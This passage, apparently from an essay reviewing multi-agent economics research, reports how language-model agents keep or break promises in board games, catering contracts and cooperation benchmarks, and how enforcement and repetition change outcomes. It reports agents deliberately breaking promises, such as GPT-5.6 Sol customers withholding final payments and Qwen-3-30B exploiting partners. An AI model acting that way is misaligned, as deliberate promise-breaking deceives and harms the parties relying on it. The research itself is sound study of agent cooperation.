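A points contract should help, because it gives the controlling player points when its partner finishes. If each player has promised the other 10 points, a player who keeps the promise gives up a 5-point chip and gains 10 points, so even a completely selfish agent should keep it. Players still broke about one promise in five, which suggests that some contracts gave the controlling player too few points or that some agents didn't do the calculation.

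These figures are weak evidence that control of the last squares causes agents to break promises. Without contracts, the six models broke an average of 32% of such promises across all boards, about the same as the 30% at the last squares. The averages also cover a wide range, from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Comparing the controlling player with the weaker player on the same boards would be more informative. The figures count only refusals to help. A controlling player could instead demand extra chips before paying for the last move, which would be a true ultimatum, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often this happens.

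### An unreliable partner

The clearest cases of an agent losing out by helping first come from games between different models. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with Haiku 4.5 and with Qwen-3-30B on the 20 mutually dependent boards. Each model went first once on every board with each type of contract.

When Qwen-3-30B went first and there was no contract, it kept 6 of its 102 promises to pay for GPT-4.1's moves, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Qwen-3-30B averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. The researchers attribute this to Qwen-3-30B using its partner's help to finish and then no longer cooperating.

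| Contract | Qwen-3-30B (going first) | GPT-4.1 (going second) | GPT-4.1 (going first) | Qwen-3-30B (going second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Points | 34.6 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Natural-language tile contract | 53.0 | 25.8 | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Coded tile contract | 65.2 | 48.5 | 54.0 | 47.2 |

Qwen-3-30B seems to have broken promises out of habit, probably not as a deliberate strategy, and the habit happened to benefit it when its partner was reliable and had already helped. It broke promises just as often when it played a copy of itself, and both copies did terribly. When it went second against GPT-4.1, it rejected useful trades and kept none of its 31 promises, and again both players scored almost nothing.

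Points contracts didn't help GPT-4.1 in these games, because they transfer no chips and Qwen-3-30B didn't respond to the reward for helping. Coded tile contracts worked because the game itself moved the chips. With them, GPT-4.1's average rose from 3.2 to 48.5 when it went second and from 0 to 54 when it went first.

Qwen-3-30B did better with enforcement too, even in the games it had previously dominated, where its score rose from 51.5 to 65.2. By contrast, the buyer in the hold-up game loses 3 by accepting a firm option at 15. An agent that profits from breaking its promises may still gain from a contract that prevents it, depending on how the contract divides the gains.

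Enforcement was less useful between reliable partners. Without a contract, Haiku 4.5 kept every promise it made to GPT-4.1, which kept 70% to 78% of its own. Together they averaged 130 points when GPT-4.1 went first and 133.5 when Haiku did. With a coded tile contract, the total fell to about 120 in both cases. GPT-4.1 lost about 10 points, and Haiku's score hardly changed. One possible reason is that agents sometimes listed the wrong squares, as they did at first on board 24, and the game enforces those mistakes too. A player that can't supply a chip it owes under a coded contract also immediately scores zero.

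Enforcement also requires a way to check what happened. The game always tracks which player is on which square, but no court could verify whether the seller in the hold-up game had adapted the unit, so the parties had to rely on an option.

### Withholding the last payment

Many real contracts alternate between payment and delivery, so each side is exposed for only part of the deal. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested this arrangement with Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the main version, a customer buys meals from a caterer under an 11-week contract that nothing forces either side to keep. The customer pays in odd weeks and receives food in even weeks.

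The last payment is due in the final week, when the caterer has already delivered everything and can't respond if the customer doesn't pay. GPT-5.6 Sol customers broke the contract first in 90% of games against a caterer that cooperated as long as they did, usually by keeping the last payment. They averaged 366 in combined cash and meals, compared with 344 for a program that kept its contracts. A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate.

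Caterers were similarly tempted near the end. Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 42% of its games as the caterer. In one game, it delivered reliably until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then stopped.

Paying in stages did limit the damage from a partner that never intended to keep the deal. When the customer paid nothing from the start, GPT-5.6 Sol caterers stopped at once and lost nothing. Gemini lost an average of 11.4 and Claude Opus 5 lost 19.6, because both made some unpaid deliveries before giving up. A smaller final payment would also reduce what a customer could gain by withholding it.

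The game's rules prohibited messages and renegotiation after the contract was signed, so a customer could withhold the final payment but couldn't first demand a discount for making it. The high rate of breaches suggests that these agents would make such a demand if they could, but the experiment doesn't show how a caterer would respond.

### What repeated dealings might change

In all the hold-up games, the agents dealt with each other only once. People who expect to meet again have more reason to behave well. Bruttel and Eisenkopf (2017) list two related explanations for why businesses often cooperate despite the risk of hold-up: reputation and relational contracts, which are informal understandings that both sides keep because they value the future business.

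The numbers in the hold-up game show what this would take. Suppose the buyer promises to pay 15 for an adapted unit, and after each deal there is a chance p of another. If the buyer keeps its word, it earns 7 each time, or 7/(1 − p) in total on average. If it breaks its word and pays nothing, it earns 22 once. If the seller then refuses ever to deal with it again, keeping the promise pays when

7/(1 − p) ≥ 22,

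which means that p must be at least 15/22, or about 68%.

The result holds only if the seller refuses all further business. If the seller went back to selling unadapted units for almost nothing, the buyer would earn about 10 from each later deal, more than the 7 it earns by keeping its promise. No amount of future business would then give the buyer a reason to keep it. The sellers in Yao and colleagues' games accepted every offer of this kind, but those sellers had no future deals to protect.

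Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of getting language models to cooperate. They used four games in which each player is tempted to take advantage of the others. In one, an investor decides how much to entrust to a partner, who can share the returns or keep them. On a scale where 0% means that nobody cooperates and 100% means that everybody does, the average payoffs were as follows:

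| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Single game | 7% |
| Repeated games with new partners, showing partners' past behavior | 23% to 32% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 70% |
| Enforced payments between players | 80% |

The instructions for the repeated games gave an 80% chance of another round, above the 68% needed in the hold-up example. Repetition with the same partner helped a lot, but enforced payments helped more. When the researchers simulated a population whose users gradually switched to the better-performing models, repetition reached 99%, almost the same as enforcement. This suggests that much of the gap between repetition and enforcement came from weaker models such as GPT-4o.

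Reputation was much less effective. When partners changed every round, the models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Showing more of each partner's history made the results worse. These figures average over all four games, and in the investment game the partner chose without seeing how much the investor had entrusted. They are therefore only a rough guide to hold-up, in which the second party knows how much the first has already invested.

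Agents may also respond to the prospect of future business. When Sajja and colleagues told their agents that they would deal with each other repeatedly, or told them not to break the contract first, the breach rate fell to between 3% and 13%. With both instructions, customers earned about as much as the program that kept its contracts, and caterers earned considerably less than it did. An owner who cares only about profit from the current deal therefore has a reason to omit such instructions.

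It is unclear whose reputation would be at stake. Wyse and colleagues point out that people can start and shut down AI agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to protect. A company that runs many agents does have one, but its partners would need to know which agents it runs and how they have behaved.

Yao and colleagues suggest that renegotiable contracts could work better in repeated relationships. Testing this would require the same buyer and seller to play the hold-up game many times, with the seller free to stop dealing with a buyer that had exploited it.
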